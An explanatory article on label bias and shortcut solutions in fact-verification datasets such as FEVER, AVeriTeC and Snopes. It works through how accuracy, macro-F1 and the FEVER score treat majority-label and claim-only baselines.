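# Label bias and shortcut solutions in fact-verification datasets, and the simple baselines that test for them

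## Claims, evidence, labels and scores

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. The task comes from journalism, where organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes publish verdicts on politicians' statements and internet rumours. Checking one claim can take a professional hours or even days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), so researchers have tried to automate parts of the work. They train and compare their systems on datasets of claims, each with a verdict label (the answer the dataset's makers recorded) and usually with evidence.

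A system can score well on such a dataset without checking claims against evidence. In many datasets, one label is much more common than the rest, so a program that always guesses it scores fairly well. In others, the false claims share phrases that a program can learn to recognize without reading any evidence. Researchers call such strategies shortcuts and test for them with baselines, which here means deliberately simple predictors that lack some of the information the task seems to require.

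### One claim, three labels

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced in *FEVER* (2018), set the pattern for the field. Researchers still test on it in late 2026, for instance in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reprints one of its claims, "Telemundo is an English-language television network." The matching Wikipedia sentence describes Telemundo as "an American Spanish-language terrestrial television network", so the label is *refuted*. If the claim had said "Spanish-language", the same sentence would have made it *supported*. If it had said that Telemundo has more viewers in Florida than any rival, the verdict based on that sentence alone would be *not enough information*, or NEI. FEVER set a stricter rule for its annotators, who were to use NEI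 only when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim.

The labels are "supported" and "refuted" rather than "true" and "false" because a verdict describes the relation between a claim and its evidence. Thorne and colleagues did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting, and Guo and colleagues point out that systems often do not assess the evidence itself. If the source is wrong, a claim can be correctly labelled "supported" and still be false.

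Fact verification is closely related to textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one passage implies or contradicts another. In textual entailment the system is given both passages, but in fact verification it must first find the evidence in a large collection, and the claim may contain few clues to what to search for. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence saying that Kauai is a Hawaiian island refutes this claim without mentioning Fiji. Many experiments skip the search and supply the gold evidence, the sentences that human annotators marked as deciding the claim, so the task becomes essentially textual entailment.

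Fact verification also differs from judging a claim by how it sounds, as some early systems did using only the claim's text and perhaps some details about the speaker. Guo and colleagues object that surface patterns cannot catch well-written misinformation. A more basic objection is that the correct verdict can change while the claim's wording stays the same, so a system needs to consult the evidence. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win a Wimbledon title, which was correct until she won one in July 2019.

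### Claims written for the purpose: FEVER

FEVER contains 185,445 claims, all written by people for the dataset. Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator received one sentence and wrote claims from it, each stating a single piece of information about the subject of the page. Claims based on that sentence alone would have been little more than paraphrases, so the annotator could also use a "dictionary" containing the first sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. For example, combining a sentence listing India's neighbours with the dictionary entry for China gave the claim that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

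The annotators then altered, or mutated, their claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK". The last column of the table below adds what follows about each new claim if the original is true.

| Mutation | Example | If Obama did tour the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | true |
| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK before | false |
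| Substitution of something similar | Barack Obama visited France | open |
| Substitution of something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | open |
| More specific | Obama made a state visit to London | open |
| More general | Obama visited a country in the EU (the UK then belonged to it) | true |

Negation is the only one of the six mutations that always turns a true claim into a false one, and English has a limited number of ways to negate a sentence. In trials, most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than insert "not". The designers then added more examples and made the interface highlight any mutation containing the word. These changes were evidently not enough, since Schuster and colleagues later found that the phrases that help predict a claim's label in FEVER came from the mutation stage.

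Labelling was a separate task, done by annotators who knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They looked for evidence on that page, on the pages linked from it, and on any other Wikipedia pages they chose to add. They recorded the sentences that justified their label and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. They were told not to use their own knowledge and to err on the side of caution. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer was not enough to label "Shakira is Canadian" as *refuted*, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the label was NEI. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence.

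The labels are reasonably reliable. Five people independently labelled 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong labels. The evidence is weaker, because the ordinary annotators found about 72% of the usable sentences when compared with expert annotators who had no time limit. Claims labelled NEI have no gold evidence, so anyone who trains a system on evidence has to supply some for those claims.

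### Claims collected from fact-checkers

Other researchers collect claims that people actually made and journalists then checked. *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues, 2019) describes 6,422 such claims from Snopes, together with the site's verdicts, the passages its fact-checkers quoted and the documents they linked to. Crowd workers marked whether each passage agreed with the claim. The verdicts include "mostly false", "mixture", "unproven", "legend" and others besides "true" and "false", so they do not fit neatly into three labels. PolitiFact uses a six-step scale that runs from "pants on fire!" to "true".

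The evidence in such collections is often rougher than FEVER's. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) used claims from both sites. Its evidence for each claim was the top ten snippets that Google returned with the claim as the query, excluding any from the site that had published the verdict, and nobody had marked whether each snippet settled the claim.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) was designed to combine real claims with careful evidence. It started from 8,000 fact-checking articles and ended with 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. One annotator extracted the claim and added missing context, since a sentence like "we have 21 million unemployed" is unclear without knowing who "we" are. A second annotator turned the fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool restricted to pages published before the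 claim. A third gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the second and third annotators disagreed on the verdict, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts still differed, the claim was discarded. The dataset also has a fourth label, for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

Datasets of written claims and datasets of collected claims tend to have different problems. People who write claims can control how hard they are and how many have each label, but the writers' habits get into the text, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues complain that the refuted claims in such datasets are just corrupted versions of existing sentences. Collected claims have authentic wording, but journalists chose which ones to check, and they tend to choose claims that look false. The evidence for collected claims may also include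 information that no one could have known when the claim was made.

The line between datasets with natural claims and those with synthetic claims is not quite sharp. SciFact consists of claims about biomedical research that experts wrote for the dataset. Guo and colleagues' survey lists it among the natural datasets and the AVeriTeC paper lists it among the synthetic ones, although the same three researchers wrote both papers.

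### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Suppose a system labels 100 claims, of which 30 are supported, 60 refuted and 10 NEI. A confusion table compares the correct labels with the predicted ones.

| Correct label | Predicted supported | Predicted refuted | Predicted NEI | Total | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Refuted | 6 | 54 | 0 | 60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
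| NEI | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Total | 30 | 66 | 4 | 100 | | | |

*Accuracy* is the share of all claims with the right label: 18 + 54 + 2 out of 100, or 74%. The other measures apply to one label at a time. *Precision* is the share of the system's predictions of a label that are correct. The system predicted "refuted" 66 times and was right 54 times, which gives 0.82. *Recall* is the share of the claims truly carrying a label that the system found, here 54 of 60, or 0.90. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

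F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot make up for a recall of 0.20 with high precision. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 values over the labels, (0.60 + 0.86 + 0.29) / 3, or 0.58. (A few papers also report micro-F1, which pools all the decisions. When every claim has exactly one label it equals accuracy.)

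Accuracy and macro-F1 are 16 points apart here because the system does poorly on the rarest label, NEI. Only a tenth of the claims have that label, but it gets a third of the weight in macro-F1. If the system changed its prediction from "supported" to "NEI" on four of the NEI claims, accuracy would rise by 4 points and macro-F1 by 14. On a small test set, a few claims with a rare label can therefore change how systems rank.

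Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that heavy label imbalance can separate accuracy and macro-F1 by up to 20 points for the same model. The gap can be wider for a program that ignores its input. Lu and Setiawan (2026) report in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* that answering "refuted" to each of 2,554 AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted gives an accuracy of 0.679 but a macro-F1 of 0.405. The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, which are 0.81 for refuted and zero for supported.

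Two formulas are called macro-F1. The more common one averages the F1 values, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the labels and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages, which gives 0.60 instead of 0.58 for the table. The difference is small here, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that it can reach 0.5 and that the second formula favors systems with lopsided errors.

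### FEVER's stricter score

Thorne and colleagues wanted a system to show its evidence as well as its verdict. Under their rule, now known as the FEVER score, a *supported* or *refuted* verdict earns credit only if the system also returns at least one complete set of gold evidence. For example, one FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Verifying it requires a sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, about the county's population. A system that answers *supported* but returns only the first sentence earns no credit. An NEI verdict needs no evidence.

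Requiring the right evidence as well as the right label lowered scores a lot at first. Thorne and colleagues' baseline system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87% had both the right label and the right evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, describes a competition they ran later that year. The winning system labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.21%.

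The score only partly guards against shortcuts. The test set holds equal numbers of the three labels, so a program that answers NEI to everything without searching still scores 33.33%. A system can also retrieve the right sentences but base its verdict on the wording of the claim, because the rule requires both the evidence and the verdict to be right but doesn't require the verdict to follow from the evidence. The score also denies some credit to systems that do rely on evidence, because the gold evidence is incomplete. After the competition, volunteers reviewed 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong and found 308 new sets of valid evidence. They also found 87 NEI claims that could be settled using Wikipedia.

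### Shortcuts and the baselines that test for them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. In their example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but drops to random guessing when the shapes move. It had learned to classify by position, which fit the training data as well as shape did.

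In fact verification, the intended rule is to compare the claim with the evidence, and a shortcut is any rule that scores well on a dataset without doing so. This definition is slightly broader than Geirhos and colleagues' because it includes rules that might also work on other data. For example, if fact-checkers everywhere prefer to check false claims, always guessing "refuted" will keep scoring well on whatever they publish, even though it ignores the evidence.

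Hansen and colleagues argue that a system that compares claim and evidence should do better than one that has only one of them. Each of the usual baselines therefore withholds some of this information. The *majority-label baseline* receives neither text and gives every claim the most common label. The *claim-only baseline* receives only the claim. The *evidence-only baseline* receives only the evidence, which Hansen and colleagues liken to answering an unknown question. The *similarity baseline* receives only a measure of how alike the two texts are, such as the share of words they have in common or the closeness of their vector representations (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts).

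## Label shares and the majority-label baseline

The majority-label baseline needs no training, and its score can be calculated from the number of claims with each label. That score serves as a floor, since a system that scores below it would have done better by ignoring its input and always predicting the most common label. The score depends as much on the dataset's scoring method as on the label shares.

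### What a constant guess earns

If a share p of the claims in a dataset have the most common label, a program that gives every claim that label has accuracy p, because it is right on exactly the claims that have it.

For macro-F1, start with the guessed label. A share p of the predictions are correct, so the label's precision is p. Its recall is 1, because the program misses none of its claims. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p). Every other label has an F1 of zero, since the program never predicts it. Averaging over the K labels gives

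macro-F1 = 2p / ((1 + p) × K)

(Both formulas that go by the name macro-F1 lead here. The average precision is p/K, the average recall is 1/K, and the harmonic mean of the two is the same expression.)

Two other measures give no credit for picking a common label. *Balanced accuracy* is the average recall over the labels. One label has a recall of 1 and the others have 0, so a constant guess gets 1/K whatever the shares are. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

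kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that would occur if predictions and correct labels were unrelated. It is calculated by multiplying each label's share of the predictions by its share of the correct labels and adding the products. With a constant guess, every prediction is the same label, so the sum is 1 × p, where p is that label's share of the correct labels. The observed agreement is also p, so kappa is 0.

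The formula reproduces the macro-F1 that Lu and Setiawan report for always answering "refuted" on their AVeriTeC subset. There p is 1,735 / 2,554, or 0.679, and with two labels the formula gives 0.405. (When they hid the names in these claims from a language model, its accuracy fell to 0.678, almost exactly that of the constant guess.)

As the majority label's share p approaches 1, so does the accuracy of the majority-label baseline, but its macro-F1 never rises above 1/K, where K is the number of labels. Lu and Setiawan also used QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, and only 5.5% of the claims in their validation split are supported. Always answering "refuted" on that split gives 94.5% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.486.

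Under macro-F1, a program that guesses at random in proportion to the label shares always has a higher expected score on a large test set than one that guesses the same label every time. For the random guesser, each label's precision and recall are both close to that label's share, so its F1 is too. The shares add up to 1, so with K labels the macro-F1 is about 1/K. No program that ignores its input can expect more than this on a large test set. With two labels, then, a system needs to beat 0.5 to show that it uses the input, and a score slightly above the majority-label baseline is weak evidence that it does.

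For accuracy, the order is reversed. On AVeriTeC's test set, always answering "refuted" is right 62% of the time, guessing labels in proportion to their shares is right 46% of the time, and drawing one of the four labels with equal probability is right 25% of the time. The simplest predictor in Usmanova and colleagues' comparison draws labels with equal probability, so on a skewed dataset its accuracy is far below that of always giving the most common label, which is the baseline a model should beat.

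The formula can also reveal when a system gives every input the same label. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested ready-made checkers on 1,500 summaries of scientific sentences. Each summary was either correct or contained one of four kinds of error, such as a wrong unit. Since 333 summaries were correct, always answering "correct" gives a macro-F1 of 0.073, with an F1 of 0.363 on correct summaries and zero on each kind of error. A checker named VeriFastScore got the same scores, so it evidently passed every summary. The task was partly unfair to such checkers because they can't say what kind of error a summary contains, but they can still reject incorrect summaries.

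### Why collected claims lean towards false

The lean towards false comes from journalists' choice of what to check, and dataset makers cannot easily undo it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to get as many true claims as they could. They included every claim with a verdict of "supported" or similar that they could find for their period through ClaimReview, the standard format in which fact-checkers mark up their verdicts. Supported claims still make up only about a quarter of AVeriTeC:

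| Split | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,068 | 27.6% | 56.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Development | 500 | 24.4% | 61.0% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Test | 1,000 | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The lean can be stronger outside English. According to *M4FC* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset of claims about images, many fact-checkers who work in other languages never write about true claims at all. Most of the true claims in that dataset are in English or Portuguese, and the Arabic claims are all false. A program that only recognized the language would therefore get every Arabic claim right. (Adding generated true claims evens out the shares but leaves a new clue, because the generated claims are longer.)

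Claims that do not come from fact-checkers can lean towards true instead. Usmanova and colleagues report that *supported* is the most common label in ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims collected from the web. This fits the explanation that fact-checked datasets lean towards false because of which claims journalists choose to check, not because real-world claims in general are mostly false.

On AVeriTeC's four labels, always answering "refuted" gives a macro-F1 of 0.19. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a model to give verdicts without any evidence, and it scored only 0.17. ChatGPT, also without a search tool, scored 0.39. The paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.23 for its full system, which found its evidence on the web, but the four F1 scores listed for that system average 0.34, so one of these numbers must be wrong. On refuted claims alone, always answering "refuted" has an F1 of about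 0.76, higher than any of the paper's systems. The system given the gold evidence came closest, at 0.74, so its advantage over the constant guess came entirely from the other three labels.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on the development set, where always answering "refuted" scores 61.0%. GPT-4o without evidence scored 53.2% and Papelo 41.5%, both below this baseline. InFact scored 72.4% and HerO 75.2%, so HerO gained 14 of the 39 points between the baseline and a perfect score. GPT-4o's low score doesn't mean that it knew nothing about the claims, because it had no way of knowing that most of them were refuted, and the constant guess relies on that fact. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* sensibly compares every AVeriTeC accuracy with 66%, the score for always answering "refuted" on its 100 AVeriTeC claims.

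The Snopes claims that Hansen and colleagues used are about as skewed. Of 5,069 claims, 64.3% are false, 7.5% mostly false, 12.3% mixtures, 2.8% mostly true and 13.0% true. Always answering "false" therefore has an accuracy and a micro-F1 of 0.643. Hansen and colleagues trained nine models on these claims, and the best reached a micro-F1 of 0.556. Always answering "false" has a macro-F1 of only 0.157, and all nine models beat it, with scores from 0.231 to 0.321. This is partly because the researchers picked each model's settings by the average of micro-F1 and macro-F1, which favors doing better on rare labels even at the expense of some common ones. But always answering "false" gets 0.40 on that average, and five of the nine models scored lower.

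A model trained on PolitiFact claims, without any Snopes verdicts, had the highest micro-F1 on Snopes, 0.597. It correctly labeled 89% of the false and mostly false claims, but only 4% of the mixtures and 19% of the true and mostly true ones. Its score was high because it almost always predicted "false".

The labels of Hansen and colleagues' 13,581 PolitiFact claims are much more evenly distributed. The largest of the six is "half-true", at 19.8%, followed by "false" (19.2%), "mostly true" (18.8%), "mostly false" (17.0%), "true" (14.8%) and "pants on fire!" (10.6%). Always guessing "half-true" gives an accuracy of 0.198 and a macro-F1 of 0.055. All nine models trained on these claims beat both numbers, and the best reached a micro-F1 of 0.351. Relative to constant guessing, that is a better result than 0.556 on Snopes, even though the score is lower.

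How even the label shares are depends on how finely the scale is divided. If "half-true" is left out and the other labels are merged into two, about 58% of the same PolitiFact claims are false. If "half-true" counts as true, about 53% are true, so the treatment of this middle label changes which answer the baseline gives. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,106 PolitiFact articles published up to September 2025. On a five-step scale, the largest label, "false", covers 33.9% of the claims. With two labels and no "half-true", 64.4% are false. They report a majority-label macro-F1 of 0.10 for five labels and 0.39 for two, the same values the formula gives.

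*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses a more lopsided PolitiFact sample, with 1,758 false, 200 mostly false, 134 mostly true and 67 true claims, so 90.7% are on the false side. It used GPT-5.4 mini to rate how misleading each claim was. With a suitable cutoff, the ratings correctly identified 92.3% of the false side and 52.2% of the true side, for a macro-F1 of 0.698. These rates imply an accuracy of 88.6%, two points lower than labeling every claim false. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure here because the ratings clearly carry information and the constant guess carries none.

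| Claims | Labels | Commonest label and its share (accuracy of a constant guess) | Macro-F1 of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, test set | 4 | refuted, 62.0% | 0.191 |
| AVeriTeC, subset used by Lu and Setiawan | 2 | refuted, 67.9% | 0.405 |
| QuanTemp++, validation split | 2 | refuted, 94.5% | 0.486 |
| Snopes | 5 | false, 64.3% | 0.157 |
| PolitiFact, Hansen and colleagues | 6 | half-true, 19.8% | 0.055 |
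| PolitiFact, Sahitaj and colleagues | 5 | false, 33.9% | 0.101 |
| PolitiFact, Sahitaj and colleagues | 2 | false, 64.4% | 0.392 |

### Scoring rules that favour one answer

Equal label shares do not guarantee a low baseline score, because the scoring rule may treat the labels differently. Under the FEVER score, for example, a system that always answers NEI gets 33.33% because NEI needs no evidence, as Thorne and colleagues acknowledge in their account of the 2018 competition. Always answering "supported" without returning evidence scores zero.

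The baseline system in the original FEVER paper scores 31.87%, about 1.5 points less than a program that always answers NEI, although Thorne and colleagues do not make the comparison. The system still labelled half the claims correctly, against a third for the constant guess, but it lost much of the credit because its search found a complete set of gold evidence for only 45.89% of the claims that needed one. With the same search, a program that always answered "supported" would score about 15%, assuming that the search works equally well for both labels. The FEVER score for a constant guess therefore depends on the label chosen, and NEI scores by far the highest.

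In the competition, eight of the 23 teams scored below 33.33%, as did the organisers' baseline system. One of the eight labelled 57.32% of the claims correctly but had a FEVER score of only 22.89%. Another found almost none of the gold evidence (0.01% recall) and came sixteenth with 30.20%. Nearly all of that score must have come from NEI claims, about nine in ten of which it labelled correctly.

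AVeriTeC's score has no such exemption. For all four labels, a system earns credit for a verdict only if its questions and answers are similar enough to the annotators'. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' model without a search tool scored 2% under this rule. A program that searched well and always answered "refuted" would still get credit for every refuted claim whose evidence it found, so the rule lowers the baseline score without removing the advantage of the most common label.

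Partial credit for near misses can considerably raise a simple baseline's score. *UO-FIE* (Xiao, 2026) describes a system for a Chinese competition in factivity inference, a task related to fact verification. Systems judge whether a sentence commits its author to the truth of something. For example, "she realized that it was raining" does, and "she imagined that it was raining" doesn't. They place each example on a scale from 0 (strongly counter-factive) to 8 (strongly factive). An exact answer earns 1 point, one that is one step away earns 0.9545, one that is two steps away earns 0.6827, and anything further away earns nothing.

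Of the 566 training examples, 363 (64.1%) have label 8. Always answering 8 is therefore right 64.1% of the time, but its average credit is 0.7652 because it also earns partial credit on the 14% of examples with label 6 or 7. Several of Xiao's early models did much the same. Another early model gave the exact label only 13.25% of the time, yet its average credit was 0.7734, almost the same as for always answering 8.

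The organisers rank systems by a different average, which gives each of the nine labels equal weight. Always answering 8 then scores (1 + 0.9545 + 0.6827) / 9, or 0.29, and is no longer the best constant guess. Always answering 4, the neutral point, gets full credit on one label and partial credit on four others, for a score of 0.47. Because the best constant guess under such a rule may not be the most common label, finding the baseline requires trying every label. Xiao's system scored 0.8316, well above both figures.

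### Training on one set of shares and testing on another

FEVER's development and test sets are split equally among supported, refuted and NEI claims because Thorne and colleagues randomly discarded claims with the more common labels. They did not balance the training set, which has 80,035 supported claims (55.0%), 29,775 refuted (20.5%) and 35,639 NEI (24.5%). A baseline that always predicts the most common training label, "supported", would be 55.0% accurate on the training set and 33.3% accurate on the test set.

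The mismatch also affects models that do read their input, because a trained model combines what it reads with how common each label was. Suppose some feature of a claim and its evidence is twice as frequent among refuted claims as among supported ones. In the training set, supported claims outnumber refuted ones by 2.69 to 1, so most claims with the feature are still supported, by 2.69 to 2, and a model that has learned the training data well will answer "supported". In the test set, the two labels are equally common, so two out of three claims with the feature are refuted. The model is usually wrong on these claims, even though it reads the text correctly, because it learned the label shares of the training set.

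If the test shares are known, a model's predictions can be corrected by multiplying each label's predicted probability by its test share, dividing by its training share, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Xiao's system uses a weaker version that subtracts three quarters of the logarithm of each label's training share from the model's score for that label. The correction is easy on FEVER because the test shares are public, but someone who runs a checker on new claims does not know the shares in advance. The shares can change even within one project. AVeriTeC splits its claims by date, and the refuted share rises from 56.8% in the training claims to 62.0% in the latest ones.

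The mismatch between a skewed training set and a balanced test set is useful for testing because a model that relies on the training label shares loses points. It would gain points on a test set with the same skew.

### The ISOT audit

A change in label shares can be mistaken for a loss of skill, or can hide one. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, tried to separate the two on the ISOT corpus, a popular collection for training fake-news detectors. ISOT contains whole articles rather than claims paired with evidence, so a detector can only judge how an article reads. It has 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable.

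Models can classify articles in the corpus as real or fake using clues unrelated to truth. Every article has a subject tag, and the real and fake articles have no tags in common, so a model that saw only the tag had an F1 of 1.000. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles. Under a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set. Verma removed the tags, the agency's name and the duplicates. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a simple word-frequency model only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining clues were mostly house style. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words still left an F1 of 0.926.

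Verma then tested on new topics, training on political news and testing on world news from Reuters and fake articles with other subject tags. The best word-based model's F1 on fake articles fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. But the share of fake articles, p, also fell, from 46.1% to 11.9%, and the F1 for a label depends on that label's share. For example, always answering "fake" gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.63 at the first share and 0.21 at the second.

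To compare like with like, Verma kept all the fake articles in the new test set and drew random samples of the real ones until the fake share was back at 46.1%. Over 20 such samples, the average F1 was 0.9427. A third test used later articles instead of new topics:

| Test articles | Fake share | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the fake share restored to 46.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.9933 | 0.9877 | 0.9905 | 0.9905 |
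| New topics | 11.9% | 0.7011 | 0.9498 | 0.8067 | 0.9427 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | 0.9670 | 0.9880 | 0.9774 | 0.9914 |

Verma attributes most of the 18-point drop on new topics to the changed label shares and a poorly chosen threshold, the score above which the model labels an article fake. With the best possible threshold, F1 would have been 0.8887. This explanation is correct but incomplete, and the published error counts allow a more detailed breakdown. In the random split, the model wrongly flagged 24 of 4,186 real articles, or 0.6%. On new topics, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles.

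If only the fake share had changed, F1 would have been about 0.97, a loss of less than 2 points. The later articles are a natural test of this. Their fake share fell just as far, but the error rates hardly moved, and F1 fell by 1.3 points. If only the error rates had changed, F1 would have been about 0.94, a loss of almost 5 points. The other 12 or so of the 18 points come from the two changes together. The new test set has more than seven real articles for every fake one, so a false-alarm rate of 5.5% produces about 530 false alarms, compared with some 1,250 fake articles caught. The same rate would have lowered F1 much less in a balanced set.

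The model did get worse at telling fake articles from real ones, but only moderately. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on label shares, is the probability that the model gives a random fake article a higher score than a random real one. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, so the model put about 1 pair in 80 in the wrong order, up from 1 in 2,000. Average precision, the ranking measure Verma prefers, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, but some of this drop may also come from the label shares. Verma describes average precision as immune to them, but a random ranking has an average precision equal to the fake share.

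DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did worse despite being a stronger model. Its F1 was 0.9993 on the random split but 0.2592 on new topics, not much above the 0.21 for always answering "fake". Restoring the share of fake articles raised its F1 only to 0.6886, compared with 0.63 for always answering "fake". Its ROC-AUC was still 0.9654, and the best threshold would have given an F1 of 0.8023, so it could rank the articles fairly well but labelled almost all of them fake. Its validation score of 0.9995 did not reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the same topics as the training set.

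Verma's last test used LIAR, a dataset of short statements with PolitiFact verdicts. The three models trained on ISOT had ROC-AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none was as accurate as always predicting the majority label, which gives 0.5635. The majority label is "real" because Verma counted half-true statements as real. The fake share in LIAR is 43.6%, close to ISOT's, so label shares cannot explain this failure. The models had learned to tell Reuters from the flagged websites, which did not help them classify the statements PolitiFact checked. Verma acknowledges that text length may also have contributed, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415.

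## Predicting the verdict from the claim alone or the evidence alone

A model that reads only the claim, or only the evidence, cannot compare the two. If it still scores higher than guessing from the label frequencies alone, it must be using something else, such as the claim's wording, facts it learned in training, or evidence that already contains the answer.

### FEVER without the evidence

Schuster and colleagues ran the best-known claim-only test in 2019. They further trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on FEVER's claims and labels without the evidence. On the development set, where always guessing the same label scores 33.3%, it labelled 61.7% of the claims correctly. NSMN, the classifier from the leading system in the 2018 competition, also reads the evidence and scored 69.7%, only 8 points more. Every baseline system in the original FEVER paper did worse than the claim-only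 model.

The main cause is that FEVER's annotators often made false claims by negating true ones. In the training set, 83% of occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, although only 20.5% of claims are refuted. For "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", the figure is 87% to 90%. *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) reprints some of the odder results, such as "Toy Story is incapable of being a film".

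Some phrases are also associated with supported claims. "Person who" and "least one" (from "at least one") each occur in supported claims 90% of the time. Both are consistent with the mutation that makes a claim more general, which always keeps a true claim true. Eisenschlos and colleagues reprint the supported claim "Woody Allen is a person".

### Ranking the telltale phrases

The obvious way to find such phrases is to rank them by p(l | w), the share of phrase w's occurrences that are in claims with label l. That ranking is nearly useless, because a phrase that occurs only once always has a share of 100% for some label. Schuster and colleagues used *local mutual information* (LMI) instead:

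LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with the label, divided by the total occurrences of all phrases in the dataset, and p(l) is the share of that total found in claims with the label. The logarithm is zero if the phrase is no more common under this label than phrases in general, and it grows as the phrase becomes more typical of the label. The first factor scales the result by how often the phrase and label occur together.

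An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 occurrences of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), and 2,000 of them are in refuted claims, so p(refuted) is 0.2. With natural logarithms, three made-up bigrams would score as follows:

| Bigram (invented counts) | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.008 × log(4) = 0.0111 |
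| purple giraffe | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0002 × log(5) = 0.0003 |
| in the | 500 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 × log(1) = 0 |

The phrase "purple giraffe" predicts the verdict perfectly, but it helps with two claims at most. "Did not" predicts the wrong verdict one time in five, but it scores 34 times higher because a model can use it a hundred times. "In the" is the most common of the three phrases and scores zero.

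The measure has a cost, which is visible in the real list for refuted claims:

| Bigram in FEVER | LMI in training (millionths) | Share refuted, training set | Share refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| only ever | 526 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

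"To be" ranks above "unable to" only because it is so frequent. Even a clean dataset has a top ten, so a better sign of a shortcut is that the same phrases also rank highest in data the model was not trained on. Eisenschlos and colleagues checked this for FEVER and for their own dataset, FM2, for which players of an online game wrote claims meant to fool each other. Of the six bigrams that rank highest for refuted claims in FEVER's training set, four are also in the top six for its development set. In FM2 none are, and the highest-ranked training phrases are ordinary ones like "the second" and "is a".

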